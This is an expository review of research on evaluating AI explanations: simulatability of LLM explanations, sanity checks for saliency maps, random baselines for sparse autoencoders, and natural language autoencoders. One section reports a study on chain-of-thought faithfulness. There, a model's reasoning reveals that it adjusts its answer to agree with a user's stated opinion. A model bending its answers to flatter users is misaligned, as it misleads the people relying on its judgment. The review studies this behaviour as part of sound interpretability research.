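Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is a net gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on the questions written by language models, as a whole, did not improve. Participants saw each question first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the extra confidence may come from having seen the question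 before.

These results are worrying because they suggest that explanations can make people feel they understand a model without improving their predictions much. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because an explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic. Still, a rise in average confidence doesn't show that the most convincing explanations are no better than the rest. Testing that would require comparing accuracy across explanations that produced different levels of confidence.

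The language model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human predictors about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but they asked predictors only what the explanation implied. Gains like those Mayne and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to people who have to guess what a model will do.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the precision metric to longer outputs, whose exact wording no one could predict. They split each explanation into small claims, such as "the summary should include the key event", and checked what share of them held for the model's output on a new input. With human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

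The gap between the tasks is hard to interpret. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation, and the study has no baseline of predictions made without explanations. The medical scores also depend on GPT-4 Turbo splitting the explanations correctly, which it did only 57% of the time. Limpijankit and colleagues did not collect plausibility ratings. Their study therefore tests whether explanations describe later outputs accurately, but not what they add to a reader's own predictions or whether convincing explanations are more accurate.

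### Training explanations to be informative

If convincingness is a poor guide to simulatability, a developer can train for simulatability directly. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another language model predict their answers to related questions. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it, and the researchers trained on the rewrites that passed.

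In Hase and Potts's main experiments, the original question contained a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the related question left the cue out. Good reasoning should show when the cue changed the answer and shouldn't attribute the answer to the cue when it didn't. The score was the square root of the product of the success rates on these two tasks. Training raised it by 31 to 48 points across four datasets for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one dataset, the predictor caught 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

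For ordinary related questions without cues, accuracy rose by only about two points. Hase and Potts also had a predictor guess from the original answer alone, and that predictor improved too on two of the four datasets. On those two, the model's answers had become easier to predict, but its reasoning had not become more informative. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, there was no improvement. Training on cues did not carry over to ordinary questions, and it carried over only slightly to cues that argued against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%.

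The success with cues may also matter less for the newest models. Mayne and colleagues note that such cues no longer mislead frontier models the way they misled older ones, and that Anthropic retired its cue-based test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Hase and Potts measure whether reasoning carries information, and whether training can add more, but they don't measure how convincing it is. One of their examples suggests that informativeness and convincingness can conflict. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model argued that this was a minor matter and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's perspective. This is a terrible justification for the answer, but a much better guide than the original reasoning to what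 the model would say to someone with no stated opinion. If a developer trained the model on people's ratings of its reasoning, raters might well give such admissions low ratings.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that developers of explainable AI (XAI) should stop using plausibility to evaluate or train explanation methods. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers that quantitatively evaluated a new method used plausibility, making it the most common criterion. Their argument has three main parts and applies whether plausibility is measured by people's ratings or by overlap with human-marked features.

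Part of Jin and colleagues' argument is that selecting for plausibility would discard some explanations that people understand well. In their example, a saliency map for a photo of a bee highlights a flower. This is implausible, because a flower isn't what makes something a bee, and the map alone would puzzle a reader. If a caption adds that the model relied on the flower, the reader understands the model's mistake, even though the explanation is still implausible. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this argument applies mainly to overlap scores, since people's own ratings could reward the clearer explanation.

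They also argue that plausibility can't measure faithfulness because the two are independent once the explanation is fixed. Both depend on the explanation, but plausibility also depends on what people believe, and faithfulness also depends on the model.

This argument doesn't establish that plausibility is an orthogonal proxy, so whether plausibility is correlated with faithfulness remains an empirical question. Shoe size and vocabulary may be unrelated among children of the same age, but they are strongly correlated across ages because both increase with age. Similarly, plausibility and faithfulness both depend on the explanation, so they can be correlated across explanations. The independence claim also assumes that people's beliefs are unconnected to how the model works, but models learn from human labels and writing.

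Jin and colleagues' strongest argument is that a plausible explanation makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. They prove that if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, a person working with the AI can't be more accurate than whichever of the two is more accurate alone.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If explanations persuade the person to accept 90% of the AI's answers regardless of whether they are right, the pair is right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79% of the time. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can never exceed the higher one. If the person instead accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the pair is right 87% of the time.

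The theorem is a good reason not to make every explanation as convincing as possible, but plausibility can still be a signal of correctness, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighting system. Jin and colleagues accept this and recommend training explanations to be more plausible when the decision is better.

In Mayne and colleagues' substitution experiment, explanations by outside models still delivered around 90% of the gain in predicting behaviour, although these models could only offer a reasonable account of another model's answer. Reasonable accounts can therefore help readers predict a model's behaviour even when their author has no access to the model's workings. But the experiment did not compare more plausible accounts with less plausible ones, so it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' near-zero correlation or support ranking explanations by how convincing they are.

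## Saliency maps from networks with randomised weights

A saliency map's appearance could be unrelated to what the network learned, even if people find the map convincing. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape, but an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird without using a network.

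Researchers can check this without collecting ratings by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. The randomised network has learned nothing about birds, so if its map outlines the bird just as clearly, the outline isn't evidence about what the original network learned. Suppose a method outlines the object in 90% of photographs, whether the network relies on the object's shape or has learned nothing. Then no number of outlines should change anyone's beliefs about the network.

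### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on several popular methods. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps from the output back to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

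Two of the four similarity measures were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third was SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. On all four measures, the similarity between a real map and random noise was within 0.005 of zero.

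| Method | How it scores pixels | After the weights were reset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value | Similar appearance, different signs |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a line from a baseline image | Similar appearance, different signs |
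| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values removed at each layer | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but that of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image (or by its difference from a baseline), so a digit on a black background shows up whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers. A user who looks only at the shape of these maps learns little about the network, although the signs do depend on the weights.

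A separate test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and is no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those for a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an analyst could easily have taken them for sensible explanations. If a method gave the same maps for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it would not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

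Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were reset. The bug may have affected one of the most striking examples, in which a trained network and a completely random one gave almost indistinguishable maps for a child's X-ray. But Sixt and colleagues' own guided backpropagation maps stay the same when the last layer is random, even though the network's choice of class depends on that layer.

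### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. To compute a gradient, software works backwards from the output and skips the units whose output was zero. Guided backpropagation also replaces negative gradient values with zero on the way back.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random network with one layer of many filters, this small change makes the map approximately equal to the input image. Write $y$ for a small patch of the image, $w_i$ for a random filter, and $v_i$ for the random weight that connects the filter's response to the class output. Up to scaling, the patch contributes

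$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

to the map. Only filters with $w_i \cdot y > 0$ respond, so every filter in the sum points at least slightly in the direction of $y$. In all other directions the filters are random and cancel out, which leaves a multiple of $y$, the patch itself. A different class has different values of $v_i$, but the average over many filters hardly changes. The ordinary gradient uses $v_i$ with its sign, so positive and negative terms cancel and only noise is left.

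The number of filters this takes depends on the patch size. For 3 by 3 pixel patches in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. If each unit takes the whole image as input instead of a patch, far more units are needed. Nie and colleagues found that even 70,000 such units recovered a small image less well than 64 local filters did.

After training, the filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so smooth patches disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The map then looks like a cleaned-up drawing of the main object, which is probably why people like these maps. To test whether the map depends on the class, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, a standard image classifier, labelled it "busby" (a fur hat). The gradient map changed drastically, but the guided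 backpropagation map hardly changed.

### Why many maps ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for similar failures in several other methods, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods start with a relevance score for the class at the network's output and divide it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, passing back only positive contributions. Each step back through a layer therefore multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries.

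Suppose a network has an output for "cat" and one for "dog", the image has two pixels, and every layer uses the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

To explain "cat" we start with the scores (1, 0), and to explain "dog" with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
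| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After one layer, the two pixels' shares of the "cat" map differ by a third. Each further layer divides the difference by three, so after ten layers it is about 1 part in 59,000. The product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one column. With such a matrix, any starting scores give the same map apart from scale or sign, and software rescales maps before displaying them.

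Sixt and colleagues proved that this also happens when the layers have different matrices, if the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Each new column is a positive mixture of the old ones, so it lies between them, and the range of possible directions keeps narrowing.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. They sent pairs of random scores back through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For nearly all the methods that modify backpropagation, the two maps had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The SSIM between the two was close to 1 for these methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest.

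DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, was an exception because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, its maps became alike too. Negative entries can keep the maps for different classes distinct. With the matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]], for example, the "cat" and "dog" maps stay at right angles at any depth. But negative entries don't always have this effect. The cube of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] is [[14, −13], [−13, 14]], which gives the two classes almost the same map with opposite signs. In the experiments, some versions of LRP that include negative contributions still produced maps that didn't distinguish the classes.

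Some changes to the later layers do alter these methods' maps. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' explanation. However, the theorem excludes matrices with columns at right angles, and a matrix that is mostly zeros can easily have such columns.

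### When a random network should give the same map

A map can also stay the same after randomisation when the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The right map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond mainly to the digit too. The similarity then comes from the pictures rather than the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

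They therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. With guided backpropagation, a random network's map highlighted both photographs, but the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The ordinary gradient did equally well, so these tests gave no reason to prefer either method.

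This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights, contrary to the 2018 paper's conclusion. It doesn't refute the explanation for the failures, though, because training on pairs of photographs can change the early layers, and Nie and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation depends on those. The objection is also weaker against comparisons between classes, which use the same network and image, and it doesn't apply to the theorem about matrix products, which holds regardless of the choice of images.

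### Noise gets the best score

Researchers have also used these tests to rank methods, treating a lower similarity as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why this is a mistake. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. SSIM, for instance, contains the factor

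$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

Randomising from the output layer backwards creates another problem, because the early layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to grass, no later layer can, and a faithful map has to leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one region's activations are ten times as strong as those of another region of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if random weights give the stronger region a positive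 total contribution, the weaker region's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time.

Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the outputs before and after were strongly correlated. A faithful saliency map should then hardly change, so it would score poorly on the randomisation test.

They also compared the rankings with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation.

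These results can both be right. Most image classifiers probably depend on the edges of the main object, so a map of those edges will do well in an occlusion test on almost any of them. The same map could be useless for finding out how two networks differ or why a network chose one class over another. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the randomisation test but recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

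### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems. Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network starting from the input end. As expected, gradient methods did worse with much of their noise removed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

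Their Efficient test doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the method scores 0.25. The idea is that a random network has no clear reasons for its output, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) has since used this test on classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

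The Efficient test avoids rewarding a map merely for changing, but it ignores where in the image the scores are. If random weights moved the highlight from the bird to the sky and left the distribution of scores unchanged, the method would score zero. Guided backpropagation might also score well for a bad reason. According to Nie and colleagues' analysis, its map changes from an outline to a full picture when the weights become random, and a full picture probably has higher entropy.

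### What a fail or a pass means for a user

A failed test rules out particular uses. Someone who wants to know why VGG-16 chose "cat" over "dog" shouldn't use a map that is the same for both classes. The map may still help to show which details of an image survive the early layers. Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps back into a classifier and found that the classifier's original decisions were more often correct when it produced a similar result from the map alone. But that information comes partly from running the network a second time. A failure may also be specific to one combination of method, network and task, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues.

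Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. If we turned every gradient map upside down, the rank correlations between trained and random maps would stay the same, so the method would pass as easily as before while highlighting the wrong pixels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also got gradient × input and LRP to pass by making the labels compete for pixels and setting some scores to zero. This may have improved the maps, but it didn't test whether they were right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accordingly treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

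A method's output may depend on the weights in a sensible way and still not help answer the user's question. In the lending example, Integrated Gradients gave income the same score whether earning more would help or hurt the applicant.

### Transformers

The explanations for the failures above were worked out for ReLU networks, most of them convolutional, so the verdicts may not apply to transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an input. They also may not apply to other kinds of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

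Recent tests on transformers show that the result can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image transformer that produces its own saliency maps. After its weights were fully randomised, the new map and the original had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But only 10.9% of the patches in the original map's most salient tenth remained in that group, close to the 10% expected by chance.

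The high cosine is what we should expect from smooth maps with only positive scores. If two unrelated maps have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is 0.96 when the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean. The overlap between the top patches is more relevant to someone who uses the map to find the important parts of an image.

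SSIM can also fall when rank correlation does not. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and tested a new variant of LRP. SSIM fell to around 0.5, but the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00. The order of the pixels had barely changed, so a user looking for the most important ones would have found the same pixels in the maps from before and after randomisation.

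For HiT, another image transformer with built-in maps, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps change greatly once all the network's blocks are random. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a transformer-based weather model, with three forecasting cases and five random seeds. The maps became less similar to the originals as more layers became random, and their scores fell almost to zero once the input layers were random too. This fall is less informative than it seems, because a random network's forecast may hardly respond to the weather data, and then any gradient-based method will give tiny scores, wherever on the map it places them.

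*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations that produce the maps instead of the maps. It represents each calculation as a probability distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and randomised networks. This distance can distinguish the two networks even when their maps look alike. In that case, the calculation must depend on the learned weights, but a user who sees only the map can't tell which network produced it.

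## Scores for learned features compared with random baselines

Researchers can also use random weights to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a network's activations as combinations of learned features. They want to know whether the network learned and uses these features, but they grade SAEs on scores that are much easier to compute. A good score is weak evidence that it does if an SAE scores just as well on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or with parts of the SAE fixed at random values.

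### How researchers train and grade an SAE

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as an activation $x$, a list of a few thousand numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at once.

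The purpose of an SAE is to find these directions. Its encoder turns $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, almost all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions $d_j$ of the active features:

$$z = \sigma(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + c$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse. The original ReLU SAEs penalise the total strength of the active features. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token, BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit on average across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. None of these objectives rewards features for being understandable to people or for affecting the model's output.

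Four scores are common:

- Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds activations. It is 0 if the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect.
- For automated interpretability, a language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages make the feature fire.
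- Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and measures how accurately that feature alone classifies them.
- Causal editing replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages the rate of intended changes and the rate at which other facts survive, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

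### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had used for saliency maps. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and either replaced or kept the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens).

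They also ran a control in which the score should fail. They kept the trained model but gave every token fresh random noise as its input vector, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then judged whether marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. For small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, the random versions scored relatively low. Explained variance was also generally much closer between trained and random models than between either and the control.

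An SAE trained on a random network can still learn a feature that fires only on the word "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" predicts its firing perfectly. This is possible because the network gives every occurrence of "Tuesday" the same input vector, and later layers preserve enough of it for the SAE to pick out. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's firing was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

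Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found anything the network learned. They add that the SAE may be accurately describing the simple computation a random network performs. They recommend random baselines and measures of abstractness as routine checks.

The score measures whether a description predicts where a feature fires, and for "Tuesday" the description does. But the score fails as a proxy for whether training produced the feature. Equal averages also don't show whether the higher-scoring features within one trained network are more likely to be learned.

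### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. Then they looked for the learned direction most similar to each true one.

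When all true features were equally common, three of the four architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns features in nested groups) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

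Wrong directions can explain this much variance because there are so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so it accounts for 0.34², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat this with what remains until we have used 20 directions, only about 8% is left, so a careful search could explain roughly 90% of the variance with random directions. An SAE's encoder chooses its features in a single step and can't search like this, but an explained variance of 0.67 doesn't require the right directions.

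When some features fire more often than others, the common ones also dominate the score. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The SAEs recovered almost only the common features. Missing the rest worsens reconstruction only slightly, but an auditor looking for a rare dangerous behaviour may care most about features that fire a few times in a million.

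These results don't show that explained variance is unrelated to recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also ran each of the four architectures at two sparsity settings on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features.

| Architecture | Explained variance, 20 active features | Average similarity to true features, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active features | Average similarity to true features, 100 active |
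|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The eight SAEs rank almost identically by explained variance and by similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.98 before rounding. Explained variance would therefore have been a safe way to choose between these SAEs, but it would have been badly wrong to take a value of 0.89 to mean that an SAE had found most of the true features. Eight SAEs from four architectures are weak evidence that this agreement holds in general, and it did not hold in the earlier test, where TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others at a similar explained variance.

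### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions with restricted training. The first has a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stay random while the encoder learns. The second has a frozen encoder, so each feature responds to a random direction in the activations, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

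Korznikov and colleagues trained the baselines on the middle layers of two open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. In their main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. They conclude that current scores are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

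The headline takes the best baseline for each score. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline kept up on everything. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
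| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines also learn a lot, and two of the three have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on when it fires, not on the decoder's directions. It therefore isn't surprising that features from these two baselines are easy to describe. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's features averaged 0.90. This suggests that the interpretability score can detect random firing patterns.

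Probing is less sensitive to them. The frozen encoder scores 0.64, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 features. With so many random combinations of an informative activation, a few will happen to track sentiment or topic.

The soft-frozen decoder is even less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a chance below 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any starting point. The decoder therefore almost certainly can't match the feature closely, but it can still move a long way towards it.

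The stricter versions are better evidence. When a direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to a feature at right angles to that start can be at most 0.31. Yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

An edit that does nothing would score 0.5, so editing scores need to be compared with that level. The difference is clear on layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder 0.05 above it. On Llama, one frozen decoder failed, with zero explained variance and probing at exactly chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Because the failed SAE scored nearly as high as the trained one, the test is probably too insensitive on Llama to compare SAEs.

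Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. If a score were unrelated to training, we would expect one or two significant results out of 30. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same trained SAEs, but the results are still hard to reconcile with scores that are unrelated to training. With only three runs per SAE, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

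The experiment shows that a high score is possible without freely learned directions. We can't use it to determine how the scores correlate with real features, because nobody knows how many real features the baselines found. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They recommend reporting the gap between learned features and baselines on each score instead of a single pass or fail.

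The paper also reports that frozen TopK SAEs scored close to trained ones on real activations, and takes this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact. But if these scores can't show that an SAE has found real features, they also can't show that it has missed them.

### Scores that separate trained from untrained SAEs

Some newer scores do better on this kind of check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used photographs in which people had labelled attributes or objects. For a label such as "striped belly", their matching score finds up to three features that together fire on the same photographs that have the label. Their second measure, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If an edit changes a bird's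 breast from plain to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

They compared trained SAEs with an SAE that had random weights throughout:

| Score | What it measures | Result for the untrained SAE (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between features and human labels | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one attribute | Near zero |
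| FMS | How well features relate to labelled attributes | Lower on one of two datasets |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Hardly changed |
| CKNNA | Whether inputs with similar activations stay close together | Higher than for trained SAEs |

The CKNNA result shows that the score does not indicate whether features are meaningful. This is not necessarily a fault, since random projections often preserve distances well.

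A completely untrained SAE is also easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, in which most parts are trained. A feature that represents something nobody labelled does not raise the matching score.

The two scores that pass don't always agree. Across the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained, they were positively correlated on bird photographs. On everyday scenes the correlation was near zero, or negative when each label could match only one feature. There, larger SAEs still matched the labels better, but their responses to edits often got worse. With only 24 SAEs (four architectures in six sizes), an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.40 to 0.40, so a modest relation remains possible. Both scores can detect an untrained SAE, but that doesn't make them interchangeable for choosing between trained ones.

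### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA made from two copies of the model being explained. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, has only the model's earlier layers and rebuilds the activation from the description. The score is again explained variance.

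The two copies first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a text. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions and penalises it for drifting too far from its initial style. The resulting NLAs for three Claude models reach an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

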